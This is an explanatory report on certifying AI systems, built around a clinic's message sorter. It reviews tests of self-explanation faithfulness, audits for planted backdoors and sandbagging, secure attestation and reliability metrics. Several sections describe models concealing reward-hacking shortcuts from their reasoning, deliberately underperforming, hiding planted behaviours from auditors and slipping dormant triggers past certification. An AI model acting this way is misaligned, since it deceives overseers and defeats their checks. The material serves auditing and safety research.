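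Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. They took 1,000 pairs of questions from each of seven datasets, which cover heart disease, diabetes, breast cancer recurrence, staff leaving their jobs, income, bank marketing and moral dilemmas. Each pair used two real records that differed in at most two features, such as a patient's age band and type of chest pain, except in the moral dilemmas, which the researchers handled separately. Earlier tests often inserted random words or had a language model invent the changes, which could produce medically implausible patients. Five predictor models made the guesses, and the researchers averaged their results.

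The explanations helped for every one of the 18 models. NSG ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%, so the best explanations removed over a third of the predictors' errors. The researchers also counted what they call highly misleading explanations, after which all five predictors guessed wrong. They report that count for ten of the models, including these five:

| Model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | NSG | Highly misleading |
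|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% | 15.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 34.9% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% | 7.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.6% | 82.4% | 30.8% | 5.8% |

GPT-5.2 gave one highly misleading explanation when asked whether a car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, explaining that since the numbers were equal, it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve, so the principle, though a respectable reason, had not decided its original choice.

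Making models bigger won't necessarily fix this. Very small models explain themselves badly, but above a modest size Mayne and colleagues found no clear trend with size among the commercial models, and making models reason for longer helped little. The problem was mostly not hidden prejudice, since in the income dataset changes to education and occupation made misleading explanations more common, while changes to race or sex did not. The models seem to have had trouble describing how they used the features most relevant to the task.

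A model's average score also hides large differences between tasks. Across all models, NSG was 42.8% on the diabetes questions and 6.0% on the moral dilemmas. Gemma 3 12B scored 33.7% overall but −30.4% on the dilemmas, where the predictors would have done better if they had ignored its explanations. A certificate for the message sorter would therefore need a test on patients' messages, and a good score reported by the underlying model's developer would not be enough.

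NSG may not measure faithfulness in the sense the clinic cares about. To check this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. If a model has some information about its own reasons, its own explanations should help more than the replacements. They did in all five families, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves, which seems fair.

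But other models' explanations were nearly as good. For the GPT-5 family, NSG was 35.9% with the model's own explanations and 31.7% with other models' explanations, and the gap was smaller for the other four families. So a model with no access to the first model's internals could get roughly nine-tenths of the score just by giving good reasons for its answer. Some of those reasons may have been the true ones, since models trained on similar text may well decide in similar ways. Still, an explanation can have a high NSG even if it is mostly an intelligent guess.

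The formula can also rank models oddly. Gemma 3 4B, a small model, had the highest NSG of all 18, at 36.5%. Claude Opus 4.5 had only 28.4%, although predictors who had read its explanations were right slightly more often (81.4% of the time, against 81.2% for Gemma). Claude scored lower because its answers were easier to predict without the explanations. A certifier who set a minimum NSG of 30% would pass Gemma and fail Claude, even though Claude's behaviour was, if anything, easier to predict. It would make more sense to report predictors' accuracy both with and without the explanations.

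### How the score depends on the judge

In the tests by Mayne and colleagues, the three weaker predictors gained 11 to 12 percentage points from reading the explanations, and the two stronger ones gained about 5. The difference remains after dividing by the room for improvement. For the same 18 models, the formula above gives an NSG of about 34% with Qwen3-32B as the predictor and about 23% with Gemini 3 Flash.

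Part of the reason is that the predictors tended to expect a different answer whenever a question changed. When the model under test had kept its answer, the predictor gpt-oss-20b wrongly guessed a change 35.4% of the time without the explanation and 18.2% of the time with it. Mayne and colleagues rightly count this correction as a benefit of explanations, but a less biased predictor would have had less to correct, so some of the measured gain comes from the predictor's bias rather than the explanation. The five predictors largely agreed on which models explained themselves better (0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1), which makes NSG more dependable for ranking models than for scoring them individually.

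Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, found the same dependence in a different setting. They used yes/no general-knowledge questions, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop, and had a weaker and a stronger language model predict how GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3.3 would answer altered versions. Explanations raised the weaker predictor's accuracy by an average of 30 percentage points when the answering model had reasoned before answering and 32 when it had justified its answer afterwards. The same explanations raised the stronger predictor's accuracy by an average of 15 and 16 points, respectively.

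The method of altering the questions also affected the results. Hong and Roth used seven methods. Language models wrote the altered questions in three of them, and the other four followed linguistic rules, such as replacing "all" with "some" or adding a relevant fact. No method consistently showed the largest benefit from explanations. Questions with an added fact helped show the value of explanations to the weaker judge, but the stronger judge could already predict 63% of those answers without explanations, so it had less room to improve. A developer who could choose the judge and the questions could therefore partly control how explainable its product looked.

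Hong and Roth also tried the test on 28 people, and this is probably the result that matters most for the nurse. When participants read GPT-4's explanations, their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, or about 15 more correct predictions out of 700, which could well be chance. Their confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. In some cases, people abandoned a correct guess because of the explanation. One participant was persuaded by a comparison of mail carriers' work with more dangerous jobs and inferred from it how the model would judge police officers, but the comparison didn't determine the model's answer.

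The study was small and used an old model, and a nurse who reads the same system's reasons every day might learn which ones to trust. Even so, a clinic might not learn much about its staff from a certificate based on language-model predictors. When people and a language-model judge predicted the same answers, they agreed only about 60% of the time. ISO/IEC's specification defines explainability in terms of a given human audience, so arguably that audience should take the test.

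### Training a model to pass

Once a test decides who gets a certificate, developers will train for it. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, show what such training can do, although they aimed to improve explanations, not to cheat. They rewarded models for written reasoning that let another model predict their answers to altered questions. Where the reasoning hid the influence of a hint, they had the model rewrite it to admit the influence, then trained the model on the rewrite. The model could keep following hints as long as it disclosed them in its reasoning.

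On hint tests, a monitoring model read the written reasoning to detect whether a hint had swayed the answer, and its score rose by 35 points after training. These tests included kinds of hint that Hase and Potts had left out of training as well as kinds they had used. On more general altered questions, accuracy rose by only 2 points. The larger improvement also did not carry over to hints that argue against an answer instead of for one. So training can make self-explanations more honest, but a developer could raise its hint score by 35 points and leave the explanations about as informative as before on everything else. A certifier would have to keep its test questions secret and vary their form, and even then a pass would be evidence mainly about the kinds of influence it had tested.

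Training can also make explanations worse while making them look better. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes how Google accidentally applied a penalty for reward hacking to a model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means earning a high score in training without doing the task as intended, for instance by exploiting a gap in the grading. The figures are in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), and Cheng (2026) quotes them in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* on LessWrong.

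During the training run, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning. Anyone who read only the reasoning would have concluded that the penalty was working. But signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%, and the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the signs are a fair guide to the number of shortcuts, the model took 126 at the end for every 100 at the start, and the number it did not mention rose from 11 to 46.

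This was a small run, and Google did not use it for any production model. In a comparable run where the penalty could not affect the written reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop. This happened by accident, which should worry a certifier. Someone who read only the finished model's reasoning could not tell that the model had been through such a run, so an assessment of self-explanations needs to include the developer's training records. More capable models can also solve more problems without writing any reasoning, which leaves less to assess.

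### What a certificate could state

A score can be certified even if it depends on the instrument used to measure it. Engineers certify the hardness of steel on the Rockwell C scale, which is defined by a test that presses a diamond cone of a set shape into the metal under a set load. The certificate names the scale, and everyone who uses the same cone and load gets about the same number. A standard for self-explanations could similarly fix the predictor, the wording of its instructions, the method of altering questions and the source of the messages.

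A certificate for the sorter might then state that, on 1,000 pairs of patients' messages that differed in no more than two details, a named predictor's accuracy rose from 70% to 80% when it could read the sorter's reasons. Two laboratories could check that. The predictor would have to be an open-weight model that the standards body kept a copy of, because a company can withdraw a commercial model at any time. A model can also be trained to suit one particular predictor, so the standard would need to replace its predictor from time to time and accept that old and new scores don't quite match.

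People who want to use self-explanations in this way have a reasonable case. The explanations carry information, including a little that an outsider could not supply from the inputs and outputs alone. They are easy to produce, and a nurse can read them without training. Mayne and colleagues argue against discarding them for being imperfect. A test that most explanations pass can still expose a product whose explanations are worthless. A certifier could properly refuse a sorter if reading its reasons made predictors less accurate, as happened with Gemma 3 12B on moral dilemmas.

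The objection is that the certificate would support a different claim from the one the clinic wanted. A gain in prediction is an average over many messages, but the nurse has to judge one. In the published tests, between about 6% and 15% of explanations left every predictor wrong, and nothing in the text shows which ones. Mayne and colleagues acknowledge that such an average may not be enough where safety requires a worst-case guarantee. Hong and Roth don't claim that the explanations they tested were faithful, only that explanations can help people predict. If the certificate's short title were "explanations tested", most nurses would think the stated reasons were the real ones, and their confidence would rise much more than their accuracy.

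## What auditors can learn from outputs and what requires access to internals

A model's written reasons may not be its real ones, so an auditor might prefer to look inside the model to see what made it misclassify a message. Developers are reluctant to allow this because anyone who copies the weights has the product. How much an auditor can learn without that access therefore matters a good deal.

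With black-box access, an auditor can send inputs to a system and read its outputs. White-box access adds the weights, the activations (the numbers that pass between parts of the network as it processes text) and the gradients, which measure how much the output would change if one of those numbers changed slightly.

A black-box auditor of the message sorter could count its errors on a thousand messages, reword the messages, change the patient's age, or use another language model to search for messages that the sorter misfiles. A white-box auditor could also switch off part of the network to see which labels change, or compare the sorter's weights with those of the general model its maker started from. They could also train a probe, a small classifier that recognises a pattern in the activations, such as one that tends to accompany deceptive answers.

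*Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) distinguishes auditability from explainability. In this view, an opaque system can still be auditable if outsiders have access to its documentation, logs and data.

### Two models that pass every test alike

*Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* (Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis, 2026) gives a mathematical argument that auditors can't rely on outputs alone. It proves a "separation theorem", which states that a sound model and a compromised one can have identical results on every test of their predictions and still behave very differently later.

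The construction is simple enough to copy for the clinic. Suppose a basic sorter adds up points for the features of a message and labels it "today" if the total is above zero. One feature, v, is 1 if the message came through the clinic's phone app and 0 otherwise. The clinic hasn't launched the app yet, so v is 0 in every message the certifier has. Model A ignores the feature. Model B is the same as A except that it gives the feature a weight of −8:

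score of B = score of A − 8v

As long as v is 0, models A and B give every message the same score, so their labels and stated confidence are also the same. Anything the certifier calculates from these is therefore the same for both models, including accuracy, calibration (how well stated confidence matches the rate of success) and coverage (how often a set of candidate answers contains the right one). When the clinic launches the app, v is no longer 0, and a message about chest pain that scores 3 with model A scores −5 with model B, which labels it "routine".

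Shakhovska and colleagues checked this on a small artificial problem with a planted weight of 8. The two models made identical predictions on the certification data, but once the dormant feature became active, the compromised model was 41% accurate and the sound one was 82% accurate. A second theorem covers features that are almost always zero, in which case the test results differ only slightly. In a simulation, the gap in coverage stayed below half a percentage point while the feature's variation was small.

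The proof is correct, but it shows only that such a pair of models can exist. As Shakhovska and colleagues acknowledge, it does not show how often such pairs occur in practice. Their real-life examples of dormant features include a trigger planted by an attacker, a misleading cue that is rare in the test data but common later, and a sensor channel that is active only under stress.

The theorem also covers only figures calculated from data gathered under the certification conditions. A black-box auditor can also make up a message with v set to 1, send it to both models and see the difference at once. Checking a dozen features this way takes a dozen tries, but a language model's trigger could be any phrase, and nobody can try them all. Shakhovska and colleagues conclude that, under the theorem's conditions, nobody can certify a closed model against this failure before deployment without access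 to its structure. That is probably right in practice for a well-hidden trigger, but the reason is the number of possible inputs, which the theorem does not address.

They propose certifying the explanation as well as the predictions. They compare a profile of how strongly each feature affects the model's output with a reference profile, and define fidelity as one minus the distance between the two. Model A has a fidelity of 1 because it is the reference. This kind of fidelity detects change, but a high score does not mean that an explanation is true. If the reference sorter already treated badly spelled messages as less urgent, a perfect copy of it would also score 1.

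The results on real data are mixed. In one experiment, Shakhovska and colleagues used a simple classifier that predicted which messages from war-reporting channels on Telegram would be widely forwarded. They planted a rare cue in some of its training messages, as an attacker might, and later added the cue to other messages. At the highest level of poisoning, the classifier mislabeled 88% of those messages as popular, up from 28%. Coverage stayed at its target level, and accuracy on validation data rose from 73% to 89%. The profile's distance from the reference increased with the strength of the attack, from 0.10 to 0.18, but the paper's limit for a certificate is 0.20, so the compromised classifier would still have passed.

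They then tested a language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, with a planted trigger phrase. When a fifth of one class of training messages contained the phrase, the trigger worked 99% of the time, and coverage on clean messages barely changed. The audit of explanations also missed the trigger, because it used clean messages, which never activate it. The model's profile also varied so much between training runs that its distance stayed at or above 0.20 regardless of the amount of training data. An untampered model would therefore probably have failed.

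An auditor who has only ordinary test data therefore needs to see the internals to catch a dormant fault. Nobody has shown that seeing them is enough to catch one in a language model. In model B the auditor could find the suspicious weight, "phone app: −8", in a short list, but a language model has no such list of labelled weights.

### Searching for behaviour that someone planted

Another way to measure the value of access is to hide a fault in a model and count how often auditors find it. In a 2025 experiment by Marks and colleagues, four teams examined a model trained to pursue high scores by illegitimate means and to conceal this. Three teams found the hidden objective.

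A later team did much worse. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest run mainly by staff of the UK's AI Security Institute. One team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged on some tests, meaning they scored lower than they could have. The other three did not, though they could have odd habits meant to arouse suspicion. A second team of three or four people had to identify which models sandbagged.

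In the first phase, the auditors had 160 person-hours and could read transcripts, try prompts and apply probes to the activations. They classified one of the five models correctly, missing one of the two sandbaggers and wrongly identifying all three sound models as sandbaggers. In the second phase, they had another 80 hours and could also train the models, and they classified two of the five correctly. Tossing a coin for each model would have got 2.5 right on average.

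The false accusations should worry a certifier as much as the miss. A certifier that rejects sound products will lose customers, and a refusal based on evidence like this would be hard to defend on appeal. The probes correctly pointed to deception in one sandbagging model, but the sound models' odd habits also triggered them, and the auditors found the results hard to trust.

Training was the most useful form of access. After training on a single correct worked example, both sandbagging models performed at their full level. Some models that weren't sandbagging also improved, so training was better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it. Still, for some purposes a certifier could train the model briefly and then test it.

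Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that ten models (counting a practice round) and one team of auditors are too few to estimate a detection rate. The other team was also trying to fool the auditors, unlike most makers of medical software.

The best source for rates is *AuditBench*, in which Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human auditors with a language model so that they could repeat the search thousands of times. They planted 14 behaviours in copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model. The behaviours included flattering users, making up citations and subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. They taught each behaviour in two ways, through example conversations or documents that described the model as behaving that way. They then used either a weaker or a stronger method to train the model not to confess. This produced 56 models (14 × 2 × 2).

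The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model under audit, and in most set-ups it had one extra tool. After investigating, it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right. Each set-up got 16 runs per model. Some of the results were:

| Extra tool | Access | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None, ordinary chat only | Black-box | 35.5% |
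| Having the model continue raw text, with prompts from a helper model | Black-box | 58.0% |
| Having the model write the user's messages, with the same help | Black-box | 53.2% |
| Forcing the first words of the model's answer, with the same help | Black-box | 51.6% |
| Summaries of conversations held by another automated auditor | Black-box | 30.9% |
| Altering activations to push the model towards honesty | White-box | 22.3% |

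So the best tools were black-box ones, but they need more access than a chat window provides, and a certifier might have to negotiate for it. Without the helper model, the same three techniques did no better than ordinary chat, partly because the investigator often didn't use them. In two thirds of the runs that offered raw text completion, the investigator never tried it.

White-box tools raised the investigator's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest models, which had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession. With the stronger training against confession, the tools slightly lowered the success rate. On the hardest group of models, the average success rate across all tools was 22.2%, and no tool, white-box or not, improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

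One reason is that finding a clue is easier than understanding it. One planted behaviour was to cheat on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test answers into the code. A white-box tool correctly reported activity related to the format of programming problems, but the investigator then asked general questions about puzzles and coding and missed the cheating. Pushing models towards honesty also did harm by making them admit to faults they didn't have.

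The case closest to the separation theorem is a model that gave only positive feedback to researchers at the AI company Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. Ordinary chat rarely revealed this, since the investigator had no reason to claim to work there, and none of the white-box tools helped. But when the investigator had the model write users' messages, the invented users said they were from Anthropic, which revealed the trigger. The investigator succeeded with this tool in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. Auditors can sometimes find a dormant behaviour without access to internals, if they can get the model to output what triggers it.

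These figures probably don't settle which kind of access is better. Haiku is a small model, and a stronger investigator might learn more from the internals. Sheshadri and colleagues also warn that behaviours planted by brief training may be easier to find than ones that emerge gradually. The success rate is generous by a certifier's standards, because one right guess in ten counts as a success even though the other nine are wrong. And since all 56 models had a planted behaviour, the experiment could not measure how often the investigator would wrongly report one in a model that had none.

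Outputs may also become less informative as models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the company is increasingly concerned that black-box methods will catch fewer problems.

Planted faults could still be useful in certification. Laboratories that test drinking water show their competence on samples with a known amount of contaminant, and AI auditors could show theirs on models with planted faults. A report that an audit found nothing wrong with the sorter would be more informative if it included the share of planted behaviours that the same procedure finds, whether 58% or 22%.

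### Whether two laboratories would find the same mechanism

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out a network's internal computations. It is useful to a certifier only if a second laboratory studying the same model would reach the same findings, and there is some doubt about this even for tiny networks.

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute XOR, a function that gives 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. A network could do this by checking that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1, or by checking for "first but not second" and for "second but not first" and combining the answers. Both methods always give the same outputs, so researchers normally decide between such explanations by changing the network's internal values and checking whether it responds as the explanation predicts.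 In this network, several algorithms passed even strict tests of this kind, and the same algorithm could fit several parts of the network.

Two competent laboratories could therefore certify incompatible accounts of how the same network works, each with good evidence. The result concerns very small networks, and language models may not be equally ambiguous, but there is no obvious reason why a larger network would allow fewer alternative accounts. A standard could reduce the problem by specifying the type of account in advance, just as a hardness test specifies the shape of the cone pressed into the material.

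The choice of units to study is another source of disagreement. A neuron in a language model takes in many numbers and produces one. Researchers long thought that most neurons respond to a mix of unrelated things, so they trained a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to convert the neurons' activity into a longer list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Two laboratories that each train their own autoencoder may well get different features. Everyone who has the model's weights has the same neurons, because the neurons are part of the model.

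Several groups reported in 2026 that neurons are easier to interpret than researchers had thought. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that tracing a computation takes about as few neurons as sparse-autoencoder features. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons in Qwen3-32B have one main function, counting positive and negative activations separately. In 2023, researchers on a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI could interpret about 1.7% of neurons in the model they studied.

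Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis and says that the percentage depends on the threshold for weak activations and on what counts as one thing. For example, one neuron responds strongly to the *Titanic* and weakly to voyages and steam engines in general, which could be counted as one job or three. A certifier couldn't use a percentage that depends on how such neurons are counted.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, an Anthropic study by Shone and Dunlap (2026), examined both what makes neurons fire and what they add to the output. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the sampled cases. One neuron in a Llama model adds the name "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. The automatic description of when that neuron fires doesn't mention "John", so a laboratory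 that relied on such descriptions would have missed what the neuron does.

The most promising work for a certifier tests descriptions of a model's neurons by how well they predict what the neurons do. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues had software agents describe neurons and gave the descriptions to another model. Using only a neuron's description, that model could distinguish passages that make the neuron fire from random text with 95% accuracy. In a harder test, the researchers switched a neuron off and replaced it with a simulation based on its description. This repaired 73% of the damage that a simulation could have repaired. A second laboratory could rerun both tests and compare scores. However, random text is easy to distinguish from passages that make a neuron fire, and the 73% applies to strong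 activations in a single model.

Larger models may also be harder to audit from their internals. Tigges and colleagues found that removing the weakest 92% of their model's neuron activations at any moment reduced its performance only slightly, which would leave an auditor much less to read. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a reply, applied the same standard to 23 open models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but more neurons in total, and the largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many as the smallest.

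The labels auditors give to directions in a network's activity, as in probing and steering, can also be wrong. In Hewitt's *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), adding one pattern to a model's activations steered it towards four different tasks at four different strengths. An auditor who tested only one strength could label the pattern confidently and be wrong about its effect at the other three.

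Interpretability teams at the big companies no longer make a complete account of a network their main goal. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes this shift at Google DeepMind, and Lindsey described a similar one at Anthropic a year later. Certifiers should probably limit their aims too, and ask narrow questions. For instance, to check whether spelling affects how a network sorts messages by urgency, a laboratory could find the neurons that respond to misspelled words, switch them off, and count how many of 1,000 messages move to a different pile. Another laboratory with the same weights, neurons and messages should get almost the same count, even if the two disagree about how the network works as a whole.

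If 60 messages changed piles, that would be decent evidence that those neurons affect the sorting, and the maker would have to explain the result. If none changed, spelling might still matter, because other neurons could have the same effect. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a single fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons.

Examining internals can also correct a false impression from outputs. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap examined models after "unlearning", training meant to remove dangerous knowledge. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. They also report that comparing each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original helps an auditor find hidden behaviours. This comparison would suit the sorter, whose maker started from someone else's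 model, but the auditor would need both sets of weights, which may belong to different companies.

### Letting an auditor in without giving the model away

The simplest arrangement is for auditors to work on the developer's premises and machines. Shakhovska and colleagues list vendor-side audits as one way to get structural access, along with escrow, in which a third party holds a copy of the weights. Auditors on site can follow up hunches, as the investigators in *AuditBench* did. But the public has to rely on the auditors' account of what they saw, and the auditors depend on the developer to show them the model that customers will get. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Volkswagen's diesel cars, which passed emissions tests because their software behaved differently under test conditions.

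Two technical methods deal with this problem of identity. They can also keep the weights from the auditor.

| Method | What it proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| On-site review | Nothing to outsiders, but auditors can explore freely | Whether customers get the same model |
| Secure hardware | A particular model got a particular result on a particular test | Whether the test was any good, and whether the hardware is secure |
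| Zero-knowledge proof | A stated computation on a particular model gave a stated result | Whether that computation was the right one to check |

The secure-hardware method relies on chips with a sealed area that even the machine's operator can't read or alter. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) proposes a scheme in which the developer sends the encrypted model into the sealed area and the auditor sends in the encrypted test. The test runs there, and neither side sees the other's material. The chip then signs a statement containing the result and hashes of the model and the test, which are short fingerprints that change if the files change at all. When the clinic later uses the model in similar hardware, it can check that each answer comes from a model with the same fingerprint.

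This would also keep test questions secret from developers who might train for them. The cost is still high, at least in the prototype, which ran an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on ordinary processors. Processing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80, compared with $0.12 on a graphics chip without the protection, and the speed fell from 202 tokens a second to fewer than two. Schnabl and colleagues expect graphics chips with built-in protection to cut the extra cost to perhaps five times the normal price.

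The prototype also had too little memory for the full model, so they tested a compressed version, which scored 51.4% on a general-knowledge benchmark, compared with 58.9% for the full model. Their scheme can prove that the compressed model came from the full one, but it certifies only the compressed model's score. Everyone also has to trust the company that makes the hardware, in this case Amazon, and researchers have broken into such sealed areas before.

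A zero-knowledge proof doesn't require trust in hardware. It lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The developer first publishes a commitment to the model, which hides the weights but prevents the developer from swapping them later. The developer then rewrites the model's calculation as a long series of additions and multiplications, with lookup tables for the steps that don't fit, and software produces a proof that the committed model turns particular inputs into particular outputs. Some schemes let anyone check the proof quickly, but producing a proof is slow. Schnabl and colleagues say it is orders of magnitude slower than their own method.

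Scaramuzza and colleagues built a framework for managing such proofs and tested it on models for tabular data and on MobileNet-v2, a compact image classifier. They think full proofs make sense for audits on demand, where an auditor asks about particular decisions. A busy service could use schemes that take less computation because they prove only a random sample of its answers, but the auditor would have to accept a statistical guarantee. They also say that a proof only informs an auditor's decision. It can show that the committed sorter misfiled 2 of 100 urgent messages, but an auditor still has to decide whether those 100 were the right messages to test and whether two errors are acceptable.

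Neither method avoids the separation theorem. If the certifier uses secure hardware to test models A and B from the start of this section on the clinic's existing messages, both will get the same excellent score and a valid signature. The fingerprints will differ, so the maker can't certify A and then sell B in its place, but if the maker submits B for certification, the signature will correctly confirm that B passed. To detect B, the certifier would have to include a message with v set to 1 in the test or examine the weights. Secure hardware could run either check, but only if someone had already worked out what to look for.

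## How consistency, robustness and confidence are measured

The value of a signed test result depends on what the test measured. The simplest measure of reliability is accuracy, the share of tasks a system gets right. A clinic would also want to know whether its message sorter would give the same message the same label tomorrow, and whether a spelling mistake could change the label. If the sorter states how sure it is, the clinic would want to know how reliable that stated confidence is. Researchers have measures for all of these, and an auditor can take most of them with black-box access.

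### Why identical messages can get different labels

Rounding often causes a model to give different answers to identical messages, even when an operator has switched off random sampling so that the model always picks the most likely token.

Language models usually calculate with 16-bit numbers, which keep only two or three significant digits, so rounding can make a total depend on the order in which numbers are added. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 1, 0.0016 and 0.0027. In one common 16-bit format, the next number above 1 is about 1.0078. If the chip first adds 0.0016 to 1, the result rounds to 1, and adding 0.0027 then gives 1 again. If the chip first adds the two small numbers, it gets 0.0043, and 1.0043 rounds up to 1.0078.

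That order depends partly on how busy the server is. *LLM-42* (2026) explains that a server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and that the chip splits up its sums differently for batches of different sizes. The same message may therefore go through a slightly different calculation when it arrives alone than when it arrives with many others. In an experiment summarised in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, Horace He and others at the AI company Thinking Machines sent 1,000 identical requests with sampling switched off and got 80 different answers.

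Such tiny differences matter when two tokens are nearly tied. Yuan and colleagues ran four models on 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. In one run, a model gave the next word "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. On a different set-up, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%, and the two answers diverged from there. One small reasoning model's accuracy on a mathematics contest had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points, but the variation disappeared when the model ran with 32-bit numbers. Accuracy varied by less than 2 points for the two models that don't reason at length.

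*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that this effect is significant for tokens with probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8 and negligible for those near 0 or 1. A sorter is therefore likely to label the clearest messages the same way every time but vary on the borderline ones, where the nurse most needs help.

Engineers can prevent this variation in output by making the chip add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), the first version of this fix reduced a server's throughput by about 61.5%, and a later version reduced it by about 34%. *Detent* (2026) describes a method that runs at close to normal speed, but its guarantee holds only while the deployment settings stay fixed.

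Engineers call this deterministic inference, and it would help an auditor. If the sorter's log showed that a message about chest pain went to "routine" in March, the auditor could run the message again on the same set-up and confirm it. But determinism, like switching off sampling, doesn't make the sorter more accurate or more consistent when patients word the same symptoms differently. It can also hide a weakness, because if "today" and "routine" are almost tied, the sorter will choose the same one every time and look certain. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) argues against making determinism a goal. Determinism still seems useful to a certifier for replaying decisions, as long as nobody mistakes it for reliability.

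### Twelve metrics for AI agents

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough attempt so far to measure reliability separately from accuracy. It identifies four concerns that recur in how aviation, nuclear power, car making and other safety-critical industries judge their systems, and turns them into twelve metrics for AI agents. Each metric runs from 0 to 1, where higher is better.

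| Dimension | Metric | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Whether repeated runs of a task all succeed or all fail |
| | Types of action | Whether each run uses the same mix of actions |
| | Order of actions | Whether each run takes them in the same sequence |
| | Resources | How much cost, time and number of calls vary |
| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy when tools fail, relative to normal accuracy |
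| | Environment | The same, when data formats and field names change |
| | Prompt | The same, when the instructions are reworded |
| Predictability | Calibration | How well stated confidence matches the success rate |
| | Discrimination | Whether confidence is higher on successes than on failures |
| | Brier score | How far each confidence figure is from the actual outcome |
| Safety | Compliance | The share of tasks in which the agent broke no rule |
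| | Harm | How mild the violations are when they happen |

"Predictability" here refers only to the agent's own confidence, not to whether people or other models can foresee its failures.

The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. In τ-bench, the agent talks to a simulated airline customer and changes bookings in a database, following the airline's rules. The researchers ran each agent on each task five times, with random sampling switched off wherever the model allowed it. They also used GPT-4o to reword every instruction in five ways, with typos and abbreviations. In further runs, they made tools fail at random, or renamed fields and changed date formats. After each task, the agent rated its own confidence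 from 0 to 100.

The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and the Brier score. Rabanser and colleagues sensibly leave out safety, because an average would hide an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and fails catastrophically the other 1%. Over about 24 months of releases, accuracy rose steadily but overall reliability rose only a little, with moderate gains on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA.

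Two OpenAI models four months apart show the pattern on the airline tasks. The figures come from two Princeton University pages on the project's website, *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*.

| | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | GPT-5.5 (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60.3% | 79.5% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.795 | 0.829 |
| Robustness to rewording | 0.872 | 1.000 |
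| Calibration | 0.728 | 0.890 |
| Discrimination | 0.567 | 0.720 |
| Brier score | 0.695 | 0.844 |

The newer model solved many more tasks and was much better at judging its own work, but its outcomes were barely more consistent.

### Scoring repeated runs

Outcome consistency depends on p, the share of runs in which the agent succeeds at a task:

consistency = (2p − 1)²

An agent that succeeds in four runs out of five has p = 0.8 and scores (1.6 − 1)², or 0.36. An agent that succeeds in all five scores 1, and one that succeeds in three scores 0.04. The researchers then average the scores over all tasks.

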